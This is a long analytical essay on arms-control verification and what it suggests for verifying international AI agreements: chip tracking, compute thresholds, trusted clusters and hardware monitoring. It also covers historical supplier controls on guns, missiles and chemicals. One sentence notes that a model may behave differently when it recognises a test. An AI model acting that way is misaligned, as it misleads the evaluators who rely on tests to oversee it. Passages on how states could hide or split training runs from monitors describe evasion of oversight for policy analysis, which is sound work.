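In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak but had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

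By then defectors had described the programme, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. Wasil and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a treaty cannot rely on members to report on themselves.

It is less clear that inspectors would have exposed the programme. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites with Soviet permission. They saw chambers that seemed designed for testing how an explosion spreads germs, but their hosts denied this and had an innocent explanation for everything. The visitors left more suspicious but without proof, even though Pasechnik had already told the British where to look.

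### The protocol that failed in 2001

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have given the convention an inspectorate. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations when another member accused them of cheating.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put its biodefence research and American companies' trade secrets at risk. It therefore saw the protocol as failing on both sides of the transparency–security trade-off.

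American drug companies had pressed the second point. Their attitude had hardened after 1994, when Russian inspectors toured Pfizer plants under a short-lived exchange of visits with the United States and Britain. A drug company can have more to lose from inspection than a maker of bulk chemicals, because a single strain or process may account for much of a product's value.

Newspapers reported in September 2001 that an American defence agency had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do the same undetected. Nobody had noticed the factory, which supports the argument that inspectors would miss small plants. But it does not show that they would have missed something the size of Biopreparat, and supporters of the protocol mainly hoped to make large programmes harder to hide.

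### The talks of 2025 and 2026

In 2022, members tried again to strengthen the convention by setting up a working group whose tasks include compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members made progress at the August 2026 session on a body to review scientific developments. They still disagreed about export controls, which some see as a safeguard and others as a barrier to peaceful research. After that session, the group had five negotiating days left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027.

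An inspectorate is further off. In a 2024 article for CBW Magazine, Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby think members are unlikely to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention soon. They argue that whenever a chance comes, members will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the American government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Software could help analysts compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images of its facilities, which would expose fewer trade secrets than a visit. But little more than half of the convention's members submit the annual declarations that its meetings have asked for since the 1980s. Inspectors would also still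 need to enter a suspicious facility to confirm a violation, and a government accused on the basis of an American system's results would probably dispute how the system worked.

### How much the inspectors explain

Most countries appear to have kept to both bans, though only the chemical ban has inspectors, so inspections cannot be the main reason for compliance. American government reports accuse only a few states, chiefly Russia and North Korea, of running biological weapons programmes today. Most governments probably never wanted biological weapons, which are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them. Many members of the chemical convention had no chemical weapons to give up.

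Inspectors matter more where a government wants the weapon or has a rival that might. The United States destroyed its biological weapons without inspection, and the Soviet Union responded by building more. The United States and Russia later destroyed about 68,000 tonnes of chemical agent between them, with inspectors present. After the Soviet biological buildup, neither country would readily have done this without inspectors.

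The comparison is imperfect because by then the Cold War was over, both armies regarded their ageing gas shells as a burden, and Western governments were paying for part of the destruction of Russia's stockpile. Russia also seems to have kept the ability to make small amounts of nerve agent. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that inspectors can help rivals get rid of large arsenals but cannot stop a member from hiding a small amount.

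Syria fits this conclusion. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and afterwards its forces mostly used chlorine, a much weaker weapon that any country can buy, and only occasionally sarin. The inspectors probably made the attacks less deadly, though they did not end them.

Inspectors can also protect a state that has done nothing wrong. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxic "yellow rain" on villages in Laos and Cambodia. Independent scientists later found that many samples of the supposed toxin were mostly bee droppings. With no inspectorate to investigate on the spot, the dispute went on for years.

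### Oversight in 128 agreements

At a workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult one another about their concerns. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

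Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has expired.

The count weights minor and major agreements equally, and an agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to monitor or easy to keep. For instance, the blinding laser protocol has no inspectors and has held since 1995. The fall after the 1990s may also be partly due to how much the earlier agreements already covered, since states did not need a second chemical weapons treaty.

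Wan and colleagues attribute the burst of the 1990s to mutual trust at a time when rivals were highly vulnerable to one another. Vulnerability is the more convincing part of the explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987 because neither would take the other's word, and much of whatever trust they had by the 1990s developed after inspections began.

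## What could be inspected in AI

Inspectors can account for thousands of tonnes of poison gas and still miss the gram an assassin needs. The problem would be more extreme with AI. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips that draws as much power as a town, but the finished model fits on a few disks, and the program that lets a drone pick its own targets is small enough to store on the drone.

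### Weapons that differ only in software

Scharre and Lamberth point out that a bomb or missile with AI can look exactly like one without it. Outsiders may see the sensors on a self-driving vehicle, but not the algorithm that interprets their data. An inspector would have to examine a weapon's software to tell whether the weapon is permitted. But anyone who examines the targeting software learns what the weapon is programmed to detect, and therefore how to hide from it.

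Even with full access, an inspector would learn only what the weapon could do that day. After the inspectors left, the army could install different software on all its weapons much faster than it could build missiles or an enrichment plant. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this speed pushes λ, the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, close to 1. At λ = 1, there are no unfinished attempts for the monitor to catch, so the detection rate τ drops out of their condition for a deal and better monitoring makes no difference. A deal can then hold only if a state gains very little by cheating. The real situation may be worse, because the model assumes that everyone finds out when a state has armed, while rivals might find out about new software only in a war.

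Scharre and Lamberth suggest that inspections could work if they were continuous and used tools that detect any change to the software, or if manufacturers built the permitted behaviour into the hardware. They regard inspection as a weak solution until such tools exist, even for states willing to accept it.

States could instead limit features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. A government worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could seek a ban on all small armed drones, however sophisticated their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. But this approach requires states to give up much more than the thing they object to. The United States and the Soviet Union could do without their medium-range missiles, but armies that now rely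 on small drones would find them very hard to give up.

Another option is to regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships or how it must signal before it uses force. Any navy could see a violation without reading the code. But a software update can change behaviour quickly, and outsiders can't observe some of the most dangerous uses, such as AI in a state's nuclear command. The promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons therefore depends on each government's own interest in keeping it.

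Scharre and Lamberth also suggest restricting chips. This helps only where the forbidden ability needs specialized chips, and much military AI runs on modest hardware. But nearly every verification proposal for frontier models starts with chips.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large, fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, which phone chips lack or have on a much smaller scale. The usual unit for counting AI chips is the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022.

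The research group Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images, in which cooling equipment is the best sign of a data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the group traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent.

Governments can also use sales records, electricity data, police powers and spies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that smaller data centres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary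 buildings, and there are many more of those to check.

A state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether governments could evade an agreement by putting chips on the seabed, and whether heat, noise or images would reveal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that few companies know how to build an underwater data centre. A government would have to hire one of them, and its staff might disclose the project. An underground site would not need those specialists, but it would still need more accomplices than an ordinary building.

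If every new chip were registered at the factory and inspectors tracked it to its destination, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. They could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot find a chip that never replies, but if the chip is registered, the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

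Sharing a list of data centres reveals less than sharing the models inside them. An adversary could use the list to choose targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because a state has less reason to break the agreement if others can quickly disable its chips.

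### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of its activity. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also uses network traffic and readings from the chips has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

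Baker and colleagues assume that the inspected state is trying to deceive. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and divide the inspectors' task into four claims to check:

- The developer trained and ran its models in the way it declared.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
- Nobody used the declared data centres for other large jobs.
- There are no large undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips.

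A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own.

**Features built into the chips.** With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is on an approved list. That software can then keep a signed record of the chip's work, which could show, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an inspector run a test on an encrypted model and see only the result. These features give the most direct view of what a chip does, but they require trusting the chip. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. China and the United States would also each hesitate to trust a chip designed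 in the other country. If the chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps.** Separate devices could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Both sides would examine the devices beforehand, so neither could use them to spy. But to tap all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic in and out of the whole data centre instead. A device would record the time and a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the hashes.

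During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could pick two successive copies at random, repeat the training between them on a separate computer, and check that the result roughly matches the later copy. Power meters and other sensors on the chips could measure the data centre's total work. If that is much more than the declared work, the operator has hidden some of it. But a developer might be able to fake a series of copies, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this.

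**Whistleblowers.** Inspectors could meet employees regularly and let them report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward.

**Interviews.** Inspectors could question staff within an agreed scope and look for inconsistencies.

**National intelligence.** Each state could keep using its own spies and intercepted messages, with or without the other side's cooperation.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, and many people know what an AI company is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But a government could give forbidden work to a small, closely watched group, and that group can shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. The Soviet germ weapons programme involved far more people, yet 17 years passed between the treaty's signing and Pasechnik's defection.

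Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified in the six layers, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have built and attacked working versions. Funding has been small. One of the main designs for an external monitoring device received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

### Checking without stealing

AI developers want to keep the model secret above all, because a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole product, which is much more than a chemical inspector gets by memorising a catalyst.

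For this reason, Baker and colleagues would run the tests on a small "trusted cluster" of computers. Inspectors would provide and guard the machines, so they would know the results were genuine. The inspected state would control the room around them, block radio signals and search people on their way out. A lot of information could enter the cluster, but little more than "pass" or "fail" could leave. Chemical inspectors use blinded instruments on the same principle.

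Deployed models are harder to check. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a government can run another model in secret. Monitoring how people use a model would expose private conversations, business plans and military work. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for such use to matter much. By November 2026 Anthropic was promising to delay using new models in its own research, so an agreement made now would probably need to check for dangerous research use as well as training.

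Ideas leave the least evidence for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence for enforcement. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for checking such limits, some aimed at secret projects and others at known organisations or declared chips.

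### A draft treaty and its thresholds

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written out a full agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
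| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² | Free |
| Connected chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

States would have 120 days to find their chips and bring them into declared facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing, after getting access to its code and data. If inspectors could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier to accept but create an obvious place to cheat.

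The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and work at half their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s then need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, n chips perform C calculations in about

days = 11,700 × (C / 10²⁴) / n

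The formula shows how quickly a larger hidden cluster could break the agreement. It ignores the practical difficulty of making many chips work together.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 4 months |
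| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could therefore cross the legal limit in less than two weeks, possibly before anyone noticed. It would gain little, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. If a useful advantage required 10²⁶ calculations, the same chips would need three years, giving inspectors, spies and whistleblowers more time to discover them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the larger the run a state needs for a real advantage, the lower λ is and the less perfect monitoring has to be. Better algorithms make the required run smaller, which moves the problem from the right-hand column of the table towards the left.

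The same arithmetic shows how accurate the sensors must be. If they can measure the work of a declared 10,000-chip data centre only to within 5 per cent, the operator could divert the equivalent of 500 chips unnoticed. That would be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days, though reaching 10²⁶ would take more than six years.

A state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With 100,000 of them, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, which leaves others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They decided against having states destroy their chips and close the factories, after which a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI. Their treaty relies instead on good monitoring and the threat of enforcement. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but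 a state could break it much faster than if it had to rebuild first.

### What exists and what needs research

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules through hardware, and rated how ready each was. Some appear at more than one level because they have both simple and demanding versions.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, visits to data centres |
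| Needs engineering work | Registers of chips, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Secure counters of a chip's calculations, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only when several governments approve it |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are among the least developed. The H100 chip, for example, already counts its calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them.

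Ansari estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions of their chips, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that started now would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for development, but think that engineers could adapt existing chips in another one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The two timetables differ mainly in whether the old chips have to be replaced. They are not independent, because both draw on estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues.

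Ansari also argues that it would be enough for tampering with the hardware to leave marks that inspectors could find later, as with the seals on nuclear equipment. A government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat, since it would affect every chip.

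Until the new hardware arrives, an agreement would depend on people inside data centres. Nuclear inspection provides precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American law requires government inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but an inspector in a data centre sees only racks of machines and has to rely on sensors and repeated calculations that are still under development.

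### Where AI falls in the scheme

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall in the dead zone of widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applied their scheme to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hickey finds them highly integrated and usually hard to distinguish, because a model for medical diagnosis can also help sort the wounded on a battlefield. Of a model's inputs, compute offers the best chance of distinguishing the uses, though the same chips can be used to simulate the climate or plan a war.

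The objects in this section do not all come out the same:

| Object | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High as hardware, low as to use | High, but a count of chips reveals little |
| Large data centres | Easy to find, hard to tell what they are for | High, with many customers in one building |
| Training runs | Low from outside; size measurable with access | High, since the same methods and models serve many purposes |
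| Deployed models | Low | Very high |
| Weapons carrying AI | Low, if only the software differs | High where the same systems are common across the forces |

A compute cap makes the forbidden activity easier to distinguish, because it treats civilian and military training alike and inspectors need to know only how large a run was. The naval treaties' tonnage limits worked similarly. But a cap does nothing about integration, because the inspected building may also contain a bank's records or an air force's plans. Trusted clusters and hashes are meant to address this by limiting what inspectors learn. If they worked against a determined state, large training runs could leave the dead zone, but autonomous weapons would stay in it unless states were willing to ban the drone along with its software.

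### Whether large training runs will stay visible

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the optimistic case. Frontier training needs huge, expensive buildings and a steady supply of the newest chips, so governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. If 2024 trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A project that large would be impossible to hide. The main assumption, as Belfield acknowledges, is that more compute continues to produce better models. Large improvements in algorithms, or in training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

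Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so their traffic hardly looked like that of a single computer. A developer could also divide a training run between cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting limit. For example, BLOOM's training took 5.8 × 10²³ calculations, which could be divided into 58 parts of 10²² each. Ansari thinks frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep improving, and quotes a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks controlling AI compute would require total control of the world's networked computers.

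That claim is too strong for today's frontier models, which are far larger than anything start-ups have trained this way. Splitting a training run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Inspectors who have tracked chips from the factory can notice that thousands are missing, even if no two are in the same building. Baker and colleagues add that a scattered project needs many accomplices. The sceptics have a stronger case about chips sold before any register existed. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking those chips down rather than trusting owners to hand them in.

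Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments understand what these models can do and prepare defences before others can build similar ones cheaply. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. It would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. States that want a shorter delay can rely more on inspecting chips alone.

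Governments may also object to the controls. Under one proposal, a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal speed unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. Whoever controlled the licences could cripple another country's hospitals and businesses as well as its forbidden training. The IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. Ansari notes proposals to require several governments' consent before anyone could switch off a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Monitoring without an off-switch would be easier to accept, though it would leave states to decide how to respond to a violation.

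Companies would want evidence that inspectors could not take their models. The chemical industry got similar evidence from trial inspections at working plants, years before the treaty took effect. AI has had only small experiments so far. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests that kept both the model and the test questions confidential.

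## Few suppliers: guns, missiles, chemicals and drones

Proposals to track AI chips from the factory depend on only a few factories making them. Governments have also relied on having few suppliers to try to restrict older weapons, usually by refusing to sell the weapon or an essential part of it.

Refusal works if the part is hard to make, the few makers all turn away the same buyers, and those buyers cannot soon make it themselves. Its great advantage is that the buyers do not have to agree to anything or let inspectors in. But a buyer needs only one willing seller. If, for illustration, each maker refuses a certain buyer 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that five makers all refuse is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With thirty makers it is about 21 per cent. Makers can improve these odds by agreeing in advance whom to refuse, so that none loses a sale to another.

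### Japan's gunsmiths

In seventeenth-century Japan, the government controlled gunmakers directly. Guns had spread quickly during the civil wars of the previous century, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. Tokugawa Ieyasu took power in 1603 and ended the civil wars. In 1607 the new government ordered all gunsmiths to move to the town of Nagahama and required its approval for every order. It approved almost no orders except its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made guns, so they had less need to sell guns secretly.

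Scharre and Lamberth call Japan's restrictions on guns among the most successful weapons restrictions ever. By their account, the government ordered a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, a century of production would have armed about 3 per cent of the half a million samurai.

Japan was less disarmed than these numbers suggest. The belief that it abandoned guns comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's argument as unsupported by the archives. Gunsmiths in Sakai, another centre of the trade, made 3,883 guns in 1653 alone. Villagers used guns to hunt and to scare animals away from their crops. In 1687 the peasants of Matsumoto, a domain ruled by a local lord, had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors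 had 200.

People kept their guns but mostly stopped shooting each other. Enomoto attributes this to how the country was governed. The authorities settled quarrels between domains and between villages, and punished private violence harshly. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villages also decided which villagers could be trusted with a gun. Lords and peasants came to an informal understanding not to fire on each other. A large uprising in 1637 broke that understanding but did not end it.

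Controlling the gunmakers did more to hold back the technology. Gunsmiths with few customers had little reason to improve their designs, and Japan did not develop the flintlock, the percussion cap or the breech-loading cartridge, according to a history of the matchlock by MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. People also evaded the controls. MLIT says the lord of Sendai and others quietly built up their own arsenals. Villagers who could not get a licensed gun bought one illegally, often from a local smith. A swordsmith had copied the first European guns in the 1540s, so the skill was never confined to one town.

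The arrangement lasted while Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. When an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while Perry's guns fired 64-pound shot. The Tokugawa government fell in 1867, and by the end of the century its successor had built armed forces comparable to those of the European powers.

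### Shoulder-fired missiles

A shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is much harder to copy than a matchlock. It weighs 15 to 19 kilograms with its launcher. Most types steer towards the heat of an aircraft's engine using an infrared seeker, which a rebel workshop could not make.

Many states can make shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, known as MANPADS. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 study by Ziegler, Hou and colleagues for the American State Department, estimates that up to 20 countries had learned to make them. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance*, last reviewed in 2023, puts the number at more than 30. Some makers started by copying. Small Arms Survey's *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS)* (2011) reports that Egypt reverse-engineered the Soviet SA-7 in the late 1970s, and that in 1974 it had allegedly given samples to China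 and North Korea. Factories have made about a million missiles in total.

Armed groups have depended on those factories, and Ziegler and colleagues found that most groups got their missiles from a friendly government. The United States gave its Stinger missile to Afghan rebels, who shot down an estimated 269 Soviet and Afghan government aircraft between 1986 and 1989. The Soviet Union supplied its own allies, some of which passed missiles on. So a few governments could deny armed groups the missiles.

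In November 2002 attackers fired two shoulder-fired missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. The next year, the exporting countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced their existing guidelines for these missiles with stricter ones. Under the new rules, members sell the missiles only to governments. The buyer must confirm each delivery in writing, check its stocks every month, and store the missiles apart from their firing mechanisms. The separation helps because the firing mechanism is the only part of the weapon that soldiers reuse, and it usually fits only one type of missile.

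According to Ziegler and colleagues, at least 95 countries had adopted the rules in some form, but China, Pakistan, Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had not. Between 2010 and 2018, China sold missiles to countries including Sudan, South Sudan and Cameroon. Russia, which belongs to Wassenaar, sold more than 10,000 missiles in the same period, to buyers including Iraq, Libya and Venezuela. The rules allow such sales because the buyers were governments, but a government can lose control of its armouries.

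### Missiles already sold

Libya is the clearest example. Ziegler and colleagues put its stock at about 21,000 missiles, the largest in any very unstable country. When Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, looters emptied many of the depots. An international team found and destroyed about 5,000 missiles, but most of the rest remain unaccounted for. Some probably reached Mali, where the local branch of al-Qaeda left behind written instructions for using them. Iraq had lost as many as 4,000 missiles in the same way in 2003.

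Governments have tried to reduce the number of missiles in circulation by buying them back. After the Soviet army left Afghanistan, the CIA offered to buy unused Stingers for reportedly around $100,000 each, well above what they had cost, but still failed to recover many of them. A high price brings in some missiles, but other holders also learn from it how much theirs are worth.

Missiles are easier to destroy while a government still has them. By 2011 the United States and its partners had destroyed more than 32,500 in over 30 countries, according to State Department figures reported by NBAA (2011), an American business aviation association. The Arms Control Association gives a total of nearly 41,000 by April 2021, but that includes anti-tank missiles. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, concludes that destruction, better storage and export agreements have together substantially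 reduced the number of missiles open to theft.

Battery decay is an unreliable limit on how long a stolen missile stays useful. Each launch uses up a battery, and batteries decay, but one missile reportedly still worked after more than 25 years, and armed groups have made replacement batteries from car, motorcycle and computer batteries.

### Attacks on airliners

Ziegler and colleagues counted 65 shoulder-fired missile attacks on civilian airliners, which killed more than 1,000 people. There were 8 in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and 7 in the 2000s. The count runs to 2018, but the last attack was in Somalia in 2007.

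The export rules of 2003 cannot explain most of this decline, because it began before them. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, is thought to have carried out 22 of the attacks, and its war ended in 2002. Another seven took place in Afghanistan in the 1980s and early 1990s. The United States had supplied missiles to both UNITA and the Afghan rebels as part of the Cold War. Attacks became rarer as those wars ended and the superpowers stopped arming the rebels.

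A shortage of missiles can't explain why there were no attacks after 2007 either. Ziegler and colleagues list 57 armed groups known or suspected to have the missiles, and the Libyan depots emptied in the middle of the quiet period. Some of these groups had used missiles against military aircraft, so they knew how to fire them. They may have seen little to gain from shooting down an airliner, or had few within reach, since airlines avoid many war zones and a large jet is vulnerable mainly near an airport. Large jets are also harder to bring down than propeller aircraft. Of the 17 jets attacked, 7 crashed, compared with 34 of the 41 propeller aircraft.

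The better evidence for supplier control is that no armed group has set up its own production of modern missiles in half a century. Their supply has depended on what governments sold, gave away or failed to guard.

### The Australia Group

The ingredients of poison gas are easier to make than a missile seeker, but in the early 1980s Iraq still bought most of them abroad. After the United Nations confirmed Iraq's gas attacks in 1984, several governments began to require licences for exports of certain chemicals. Each government had its own list, so an Iraqi buyer refused in one country could try another.

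Australia proposed that exporters use the same list. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 and formed what became the Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Members require export licences for more than 60 chemicals and for equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, and later added germs and toxins. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. Although this rule against undercutting is not legally binding, it makes the members' separate decisions more like a single decision.

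The group did not stop Iraq. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat kept supplying it with thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, until 1988, the year of the attack on Halabja. A Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Iraq also worked to make its own ingredients in plants near Fallujah that West German companies had helped build.

Export licences also don't cover domestic purchases. Aum Shinrikyo bought the chemicals for its sarin inside Japan, a founding member of the Australia Group. Some ingredients are too common to watch closely. Isopropanol, which is used in sarin, is also sold as rubbing alcohol. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies that had shipped 168 tonnes of it to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences.

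Scharre and Lamberth still judge the group generally successful. They point out that, unlike the parties to most export agreements, its members have themselves renounced the weapons concerned. This has been true only since the 1990s, as the United States still had a large stockpile in 1985. Having renounced the weapons, members can better answer the complaint that they are protecting a military advantage. The group's effect is hard to measure because the Chemical Weapons Convention has covered much of the same trade since 1997. The group probably makes gas slower and more expensive to acquire, but a government with a chemical industry and a few years can get around its controls.

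### Small arms

Rifles and pistols meet none of the conditions for control at the source. More than 1,000 companies in about 100 countries make guns, gun parts or ammunition. The Soviet Union gave its allies the designs and tools for the Kalashnikov, and factories in many countries have since made tens of millions of the rifles. Even if all these makers refused a buyer, a workshop could still make the gun. Rebels in Myanmar have used a gun designed to be built with a 3D printer and parts from a hardware shop.

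Even a complete halt in gun production would take decades to have much effect. By the usual estimate, the world had about a billion guns in 2017, some 85 per cent of them held by civilians, and a well-kept rifle can outlast its owner. In 2012 Syrian rebels found a store of German assault rifles from the Second World War. Guns also spread quickly when a state fails. In 1997 Albanians looted more than half a million weapons from army depots, and many ended up in the war in neighbouring Kosovo.

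International rules on this trade are weak. States promised in a 2001 United Nations programme to mark guns, keep records and guard their stocks, but the programme is not binding and nobody verifies compliance. The rules on small arms in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) are also non-binding guidelines. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is binding. It forbids a government to export weapons that it knows will be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and requires it to weigh other risks before it approves a sale. But each government assesses those risks itself. Russia and India never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

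Ammunition might be a better point of control, because fighters use it up and have to keep buying more. In 1632 the Tokugawa government appointed officials to supervise gunpowder and ammunition. But modern armed groups mostly fire the same cartridges as national armies, so they can capture them, steal them or buy them from corrupt soldiers.

### Drones and rules written for missiles

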